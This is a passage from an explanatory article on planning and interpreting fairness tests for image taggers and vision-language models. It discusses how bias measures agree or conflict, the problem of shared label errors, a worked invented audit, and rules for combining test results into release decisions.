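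Writing the plan can also reveal that a test isn't ready. Alseelawi and Aljumaily intended to compare the quality of a model's answers about different groups, but they left this out of their registered hypotheses because nobody had yet written the scoring rules. They also had draft questions reviewed before testing any model, and 24 of 25 sets needed correction. Three prompts instructed the model to do what they were meant to test, for example to write about different groups "with the same depth and style".

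### Harms nobody thought of

The main objection to naming harms beforehand is that testers could overlook the others, and Katzman and colleagues agree that nobody can foresee every harm. Other safeguards have similar gaps. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, generally covers harms that the provider expects. User reports after release cover only the harms that users recognise and bother to report.

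The usual reply is that testers can also search for unexpected harms, as long as they report that search separately. Meding and Hagendorff recommend labelling such work as exploratory so that readers treat its results with caution. Wang, Bai and colleagues' finding about lipstick and other things people wear shows the value of this approach. It wasn't in their registered plan, and they said so when they reported it.

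A tester can also check exploratory findings on new data. For example, the tester could split the photos in half and compare how often 200 tags appear for women and men in the first half. If the system has no real gaps, about ten tags will still show a significant difference by chance. If the tester checks only those ten in the second half, on average fewer than one will show it again. The tester can therefore search broadly in the first half, as the upper-bound searches did in the VinVL study, because a false alarm there only adds the time needed to check it.

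This reply answers most of the objection, because naming one harm doesn't stop anyone from looking for others. But a team whose system has just passed the planned test has little reason to keep looking, so the plan should set aside time for exploration and involve people outside the team. Outsiders found several faults in Twitter's cropping tool that the company's own study had missed.

A company could also use the label "exploratory" as an excuse to shelve an embarrassing finding that nobody has confirmed. That would be reasonable for a small difference in how often men and women get the tag "smile", but a single photo of Black people tagged "gorillas" is enough reason to act. The plan should therefore list some outputs that require a fix the first time they appear.

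Exploring groups and tags also works better than exploring measures. Meding and Hagendorff doubt that exploring measures is useful, and someone who tries enough of them is likely to find one that the system passes.

A public plan can't stop a developer from running the test privately first and then registering whatever the system is sure to pass. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* suggests that independent bodies keep some test material under controlled access, which would make this much harder.

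### What testers do in practice

The interviews by Harvey and colleagues provide some evidence from practice, although they concern language systems, not vision systems. Seven of the 12 participants described being unable to use published tests because the tests' makers had not clearly defined what they were measuring or linked it to any existing theory. One had examined a dataset that was supposed to reveal gender bias in software for detecting hate speech. Many of its examples contained words about gender but had nothing to do with gender bias.

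Many participants had built their own tests from private data because published ones didn't fit their product closely enough. A written statement of the harm each test should detect would be especially useful here, because outsiders can't look at the data to work out what the test measures.

One participant's employer preferred a small set of fixed cases that the system had to pass before release, as in ordinary software testing. The participant gave the example of 30 cases. This method suits errors that are unacceptable even once, but 30 cases are too few to show how often errors occur.

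Some participants gave low priority to harms with no clear fix. The choice of harms to measure then depends on the available remedies, which is the reverse of what Katzman and colleagues recommend. Four participants said they had little incentive to measure representational harms, especially compared with problems such as a product working less well for some users.

Filling in a table like the one above takes little time compared with building a test. It is harder to know enough about the people affected to fill it in correctly. Two participants said that measuring these harms takes cultural knowledge or social science expertise that evaluators may lack. A team without that knowledge could register a test for a stereotype that people don't recognise, such as that keyboards are for men. Evaluators can catch this mistake with little effort before the test begins by asking roughly 20 people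 whether they recognise the stereotype, as Wang, Bai and colleagues did for each object.

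## How to interpret tests that agree or disagree

Fairness tests that use the same flawed photos can agree on a mistake, and two sound tests can disagree because they measure different parts of a harm. People tend to overlook this, treating agreement as confirmation and assuming that disagreement means one test is wrong.

### How often fairness tests agree

Much of the evidence comes from CLIP, a family of models that many vision systems use as a component. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and its developers train it to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. A tester can look for bias in the embeddings themselves, for instance by checking whether photos of young people are closer to pleasant words than photos of old people are.

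1. For each photo, subtract its average similarity to unpleasant words from its average similarity to pleasant words.
2. Subtract the old people's average result from the young people's, and divide by the standard deviation of the results for both groups together.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 tests of this kind on 131 versions of CLIP. The correlation in the title is between the bias scores and the models' accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, not between different bias tests. The strongest correlations were for tests that don't involve people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, they were 0.44 to 0.69 for tests of whether flowers are more pleasant than insects, and 0.71 to 0.82 for musical instruments and weapons. A model that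 performs well on images will probably learn such associations. Most of the correlations for race and age could have arisen by chance, and two of those for gender were negative.

The same study contains some discouraging evidence about agreement between tests. The researchers ran each comparison with pictures, with text and with mixtures of the two. The models associated older people with pleasantness when tested with pictures alone, but favoured younger people when tested with text alone. The researchers suggest this may be because the old-fashioned names in the text versions are rare in training data. Two testers would have reported opposite biases if one had used only pictures and the other only text.

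Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, compared a bias score more directly with the results of a task. In one experiment, they took 1,000 face images from each of six groups, such as Black women and white men, and scored each image by its similarity to the 25 most positive and 25 most negative words in a list of 20,000. They then had the model retrieve the 500 words closest to the image, and averaged the ratings that people had given those words. The two measures agreed if an image with a negative score also retrieved negative words. Across 114 analyses of three models, the average correlation was 0.83.

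That correlation is high partly because both measures used the same faces, word list and embeddings, so an image that lies close to "kind" and far from "abusive" will do well on both. The correlations were about the same, 0.86 and 0.85, in baseline experiments that checked only whether the models retrieved matching content, such as pleasant pictures for pleasant words. The researchers reply that the link is not trivial, because it was weaker for groups that are rare in the training data. The weaker link is a good reason to distrust embedding scores for those groups, but it doesn't make the two measures independent. The correlation also compares images within one group, so it can't show how differently the model treats two groups.

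Agreement is much weaker when tests ask different questions. *VIGNETTE*, a benchmark by Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025), consists of more than 30 million artificial images, mostly of two people side by side, with four kinds of question:

- factual questions, such as what one of the people is doing
- questions about ability, such as who is struggling with the task
- questions about character, such as which of two people is dishonest
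- questions about decisions, such as whom to hire as a cook.

LLaVA-1.6 did better than two other models on the factual questions for all eight kinds of identity in the benchmark, including age, religion and nationality, but it got poor scores for stereotyping on all eight. This makes sense, because a model can be more accurate about what a picture shows, such as a man cooking, and still guess at things a face can't show, such as whether he is dishonest.

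Results for particular groups also conflicted. The models rated college students well on ability but seldom chose them for roles, and they stereotyped Black, Moroccan and Nepali people but often chose them. Old people and people with glasses, however, got low scores throughout. Raj and colleagues conclude that a model's answers to one kind of question do not predict its answers to another, so testers should ask all four kinds.

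Some of the conflict may be noise. When the researchers put each question to one model in three wordings, it gave the same answer to all three only 59% to 70% of the time. Two tests can't be expected to agree with each other more than each agrees with itself. Statisticians express this limit as a formula:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability here means the correlation between a test's results and its results on a repeat. If both tests have a reliability of 0.6, their results will correlate at about 0.6 even if they measure exactly the same thing. It is worth rerunning each test with new wording or new photos before explaining why two results differ.

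Raj and colleagues also repeated the hiring-type questions for cooking and programming on real photographs. The rates at which the models chose each group differed from those on artificial images by 2.9 percentage points on average, and by 50 points in the worst case. The average agreement is more informative than the agreement between CLIP's embeddings and its retrieval, because the real and artificial images came from different sources.

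### The record for language models

Researchers reached similar conclusions about text earlier. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) made word embeddings more or less biased, then used them in software that works out whom a pronoun refers to or detects hate speech. Across hundreds of models, they found no reliable correlation between the bias in the embeddings and the gaps in the software's performance. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found that two versions of the same test could disagree. They measured the link between gender and jobs by inserting words into bland sentences, and the scores from "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" were slightly negatively correlated.

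Those models are out of date, but the problem remains. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They adapted a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. Two tests of the same concept should rank models similarly even if one uses multiple-choice questions and the other free text (convergent validity), and they should agree more than two tests of different concepts that both use multiple-choice questions (discriminant validity).

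Many of the safety benchmarks failed the first check, because tests of the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Some also failed the second, because tests with a similar design sometimes agreed more than tests of the same concept did. For example, models' rankings on the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used test for social bias, were more like their rankings on reasoning tests than their rankings on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, this score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

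Two tests of bias might agree only weakly and still both be sound, if one covers insults and the other covers unequal error rates. When tests define bias differently, a high score on one is no reason to expect a high score on the other.

### When the photos cause the disagreement

Tests can also disagree because of what else is in the photos. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied four photo collections that researchers use to test for gender bias. They took equal numbers of women and men from each, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and reduced every photo to a list of the objects that software detected in it. A simple classifier trained on such lists guessed the gender label correctly for 71% to 81% of the people, depending on the collection. Even with photos shrunk to eight pixels by eight, which preserve little except colour,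 a classifier guessed correctly 56% to 68% of the time.

A model that responds to kitchens or sports equipment will therefore seem to respond to gender. To find out how much this matters, Hirota and colleagues asked vision-language models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and took the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women as the bias score. They then blacked out some of the objects, blurred the background, or changed the colours or lighting, and calculated the score again. They report the effect as a percentage:

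sensitivity = 100 × |(original score − new score) / original score|

Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20% on average, ranging from 3% on one collection to 35% on another. Changes in lighting, which is barely related to gender in three of the four collections, had much less effect. People could still recognise the gender of the person in almost all the edited photos.

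The formula is misleading when the original score is close to zero. After a slight background blur, LLaVA-OneVision's score on one collection went from −1.13 to −3.01 percentage points, a 166% change under the formula. The same blur moved the score of another model, Qwen2-VL, from 3.82 to 4.92 points on a different collection, a 29% change. The first shift was less than twice as large as the second in points, but almost six times as large as a percentage. The formula is undefined when the original score is exactly zero.

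Hirota and colleagues left out scores smaller than half a point because percentage changes can be misleadingly large when scores are near zero. But this excludes the scores of models that look fair, which a buyer would most like to check. For example, InternVL-2.5 went from −0.09 to 0.09 points on one collection after a slight blur. The formula gives a 200% change, although neither score is meaningfully different from zero. Reporting the change in points beside the percentage would avoid the problem.

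The researchers also report that these edits can reverse a ranking. On one collection, Qwen2-VL was the least biased model before objects were blacked out and the second most biased afterwards. This change matters less because Qwen2-VL had practically tied with the next two models before the edits, with a score of 0.65 points against their 0.68 and 0.72. The ranking also excluded InternVL-2.5, whose original score was 0.00.

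The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. LLaVA-OneVision answered "yes" more often for women on all four collections and after every edit, while Qwen2-VL and another model, EAGLE, did so for men. A tester could defend a claim about which gender gets more "yes" answers from these models, but not about exactly how many more. The score also combines questions about good and bad traits, so it doesn't show which gender a model describes more favorably.

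Hirota and colleagues go too far in concluding that current tests reflect the models' responses to such incidental features, not gender bias. Suppose a model rates people photographed in kitchens as less suited to engineering. If women appear in kitchens more often in the photos that real users upload, the model will treat women worse, even if it reacts only to the kitchens. Testers should keep the kitchens if the concern is how the system treats women's photos in practice, and remove them if the concern is whether it reacts to gender itself. The two tests could give different results for the same model, and both could be right.

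### Disagreement produced by a formula

Some disagreement between fairness tests comes from arithmetic. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes a four-step Fairness Disagreement Index to measure how much several fairness measures conflict.

1. Rescale each measure so that the group with the lowest value gets 0 and the group with the highest gets 1.
2. For each pair of measures, take the average difference between the groups' rescaled values.
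3. For each pair, take the average difference between the groups' ranks.
4. Average the results of steps 2 and 3, and then average over all the pairs.

An index of zero means perfect agreement, and Alsayed treats values above 1 as substantial disagreement. Two face recognition models scored between 0.99 and 1.14.

The photo collection had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, with A to F in one group, G to L in the next, and so on. Alsayed acknowledges this and says the aim was to study the measures themselves. But the experiment can't show how much the measures disagree when people are grouped by race or gender.

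The larger problem is visible in the preprint's own example, where every measure gives the same order.

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Group A does best on all three measures and Group D does worst, yet the formula gives this table an index of about 0.91. It treats all three columns alike, although high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad. It therefore ranks Group A highest on accuracy and lowest on both error rates, and counts this as complete disagreement.

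Replacing accuracy with the error rate means that higher values are worse in every column. The values for the four groups become 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.17, and the index falls to about 0.02, so almost all the disagreement came from the direction of one column. Alsayed also found that the rank-based part of the index stayed constant at different thresholds and took this as a sign of a fundamental conflict, but a column scored in the opposite direction from the others would also keep it constant.

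The table also can't be correct as printed. Overall accuracy has to lie between the accuracy on pairs of different people and the accuracy on pairs of the same person. For Group A those are 95% and 97%, but the table gives an overall accuracy of 90%.

Fairness measures can still conflict, as Chouldechova proved for equal error rates and equally reliable answers. Alsayed's results include a real example, in which raising the threshold shrank the gap in false positives but widened the gap in false negatives. But anyone counting conflicts first needs to check that a high value means the same thing on every measure.

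### Agreement that comes from a shared error

False agreement is harder to notice because people rarely look for mistakes when results match. Suppose each of two tests gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, so agreement is strong evidence. If both errors come from the same flawed photos, the chance stays close to 5%, and the second test adds almost no evidence.

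Errors in group labels can reverse a result. In an invented example, a tester has photos of 100 male and 100 female doctors, and annotators mistake the 20 women with short hair for men. The tagger correctly tags as doctors 90 of the men, 72 of the 80 women with long hair, and 10 of the 20 women with short hair. Its true detection rate is 90% for men and 82% for women, but the annotators' labels give 83% for men and 90% for women.

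| | Men tagged "doctor" | Women tagged "doctor" | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the annotators' labels | 100 of 120 (83%) | 72 of 80 (90%) | Women, by 7 points |
| With the doctors' own answers | 90 of 100 (90%) | 82 of 100 (82%) | Men, by 8 points |

A performance test with the annotators' labels would favour women, and so would a distribution test on the same photos. A tester might take this agreement as confirmation. A perturbation test that changed only the length of the women's hair would not need the labels and could reveal the problem.

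FHIBE, the Sony benchmark with self-reported labels, avoids this kind of error. Few older collections can be improved in the same way, because most consist of photos gathered from the internet. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reports that the creators of seven well-known collections have withdrawn them, so testers can no longer repeat the original experiments on the same photos.

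FHIBE is a partial solution. Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* lists the intended tasks, such as detecting faces and bodies, estimating poses and matching faces, but not tagging or captioning. The licence allows people to use the photos only for evaluation. That helps keep the test independent of the system, because a model trained on the test photos would look better than it is. But two tests that used FHIBE would still share its backgrounds and cameras.

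A tester can list what each pair of tests shares, such as photos, group labels, annotators, word lists and the software that scored the answers. Agreement between two tests deserves more weight when they share less.

### An invented audit

Suppose a tester checks a photo tagger for demeaning tags and for the stereotype that professional work is for men. The test set has 1,000 photos of men and 1,000 of women, including 100 of male doctors and 100 of female doctors in similar clothes and settings. Everyone pictured reported their own gender. The margins in the table are at the 95% confidence level.

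| Test | What the tester did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | Searched the tags on all 2,000 photos for listed slurs | None found |
| Performance | Counted the doctors tagged "doctor" | 90 of 100 men, 88 of 100 women. Gap of 2 points, ± 8.7 |
| Distribution | Counted the photos with any profession tag | 60% of men, 45% of women. Gap of 15 points, ± 4.3 |
| Perturbation | Swapped men's and women's faces in 200 photos, half of each gender | 6 photos gained or lost a profession tag |

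Finding no slurs in 2,000 photos is reassuring but limited evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. In an app with a billion photos, that would be 1.5 million.

The doctor test is the least informative, although its small gap looks reassuring. The true difference could be anything from about 7 points in women's favour to about 11 points in men's. The tester can't call this a clean result unless an 11-point gap would be acceptable. Reducing the margin of error to three points would take about 835 doctors of each gender.

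Chance can't easily explain the gap in profession tags, and the true gap is probably between 11 and 19 points. But the test doesn't show why the gap exists.

Even if all six tag changes in the face-swap test fitted the stereotype, with women's photos gaining a profession tag and men's photos losing one, faces would account for only about three points of the 15-point gap. Allowing for the small sample, the figure might be six. Most of the gap probably has another source. The swap didn't change hair, clothes or posture, however, so the tagger could still be responding to other signs of gender.

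These results don't contradict each other. The tagger gives women fewer profession tags, faces seem to explain little of the difference, and the tagger does not have a very large problem with women doctors. The two remaining possibilities are that fewer of the women were photographed at work or that the tagger overlooks women in other jobs.

The next step is to find out how many people in the photos were working. Suppose 640 men and 480 women were, and the tagger put profession tags only on people at work. Then it tagged 94% of the working men (600 of 640) and 94% of the working women (450 of 480). The gap comes from the photos and would probably change with a new collection, although accurate tags can still stereotype. If 640 women were working too, the tagger found 94% of the men but only 70% of the women. In that case the developer should compare the results job by job to see where the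 tagger misses women.

The results also depend on who decides whether someone is working. Annotators who assume that a woman in an office is a visitor would make the same mistake as the tagger, and the results would agree because of that shared error. Asking the people in the photos whether they were working avoids this.

### Common patterns

The same reasoning applies to other combinations. The table gives the conclusion that each pattern supports, assuming the tester named the harm beforehand.

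| Pattern | Further facts | Warranted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All the tests find harm | They use different photos and labels | The harm is very likely real. Its size may still be uncertain, so report each estimate |
| All the tests find harm | They share photos or labels | Either the system or the test data has a problem. Repeat one test with new photos |
| One test finds harm | It is the only test able to detect that harm, and the result is clear | The finding stands. The other results help to narrow down the cause |
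| One test finds harm | Another test of the same claim, with enough photos, finds none | Look for differences in photos, groups or thresholds before choosing between them |
| One test finds harm | The result is barely significant, and the tester ran many tests | Treat it as a lead and check it on new photos |
| No test finds harm | Each could have detected a gap that matters | The system probably doesn't cause the named harm at that level, on photos like these |
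| No test finds harm | Some tests were small, or none suited the harm | No conclusion is possible yet |

Counting how many tests pass and fail would hide most of these distinctions. One of the audit's four tests found a problem, so a majority vote would have cleared the tagger, even though the doctor test was too small to count as evidence of fairness and the slur search concerned a different harm.

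### Three ways to combine the results

A developer who has to approve or reject a system could require it to pass every test. This rule suits outputs that are unacceptable even once, and it prevents a good result on one harm from hiding a bad result on another. But it can be too strict because false alarms add up. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfectly fair system will fail at least one of four independent tests about 19% of the time. The rule can also be impossible to meet, as when a disease-detection tool has to satisfy criteria that cannot all hold at once.

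The rule can also be too lenient if a tagger passes whenever the tester finds no statistically significant gap. Suppose a tagger recognises 18 of 20 men doctors and 14 of 20 women doctors. The 20-point gap isn't significant with so few photos, so the tagger passes. A company could therefore pass more tests by using fewer photos, unless passing requires the gap's whole margin of error to lie below a stated limit, as in the plan for the "nurse" tag.

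A tester can also combine the results into a single score with a weighted index. If the tester gives equal weight to the four figures from the audit, 0% for slurs, 2 points for doctors, 15 points for profession tags and 3% for face swaps, the average is 5. A second tagger with a result of 5 on every test gets the same score, even though it puts slurs on one photo in 20. Few people would call the two equally fair. Different weights could fix this example, but the tester would have to decide how many points of difference in profession tags are as bad as one slur. As in face recognition, the choice of weights can determine which system gets the better score.

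Hirota and colleagues suggest an index of this kind, which combines a model's bias score with its sensitivity to edits:

combined score = bias × (1 + α × sensitivity)

The weight α reflects how much the tester cares about stability. A model with a bias of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% has been described as more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. But with α at 1, their combined scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the second model ranks better. The first ranks better only if α is greater than 2, so the judgement that it is the better model has to come from the tester's choice of α.

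An index is most useful for tracking one system over time. If a developer runs the same four tests with the same weights on every new version, a sudden rise in the index is a reason to look at the separate results. Comparing different companies' systems is riskier, because the companies may have improved whatever the index weights most heavily.

The remaining option is to report a profile that gives each result its own row, along with its margin of error, the smallest gap the test could have detected, and the photos and labels it shares with other tests. A reader who cares most about slurs can then find that result directly instead of trying to infer it from an average. However, a profile leaves the decision to readers, who may disagree, and suppliers can still quote only the flattering rows.

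Much of that drawback disappears if the tester attaches a consequence to each row before seeing the results. For the invented tagger, the plan might say that any listed slur blocks the release until the developers fix it. A gap of more than five points in profession tags would require checking how many people in the photos were at work, and a gap that large among people at work would also block the release. The doctor test would count as passed only if its whole margin lay below five points. Under that plan, the tagger can't be released yet, because the developers need more photos of doctors and need to ask the people in the photos whether they were working.
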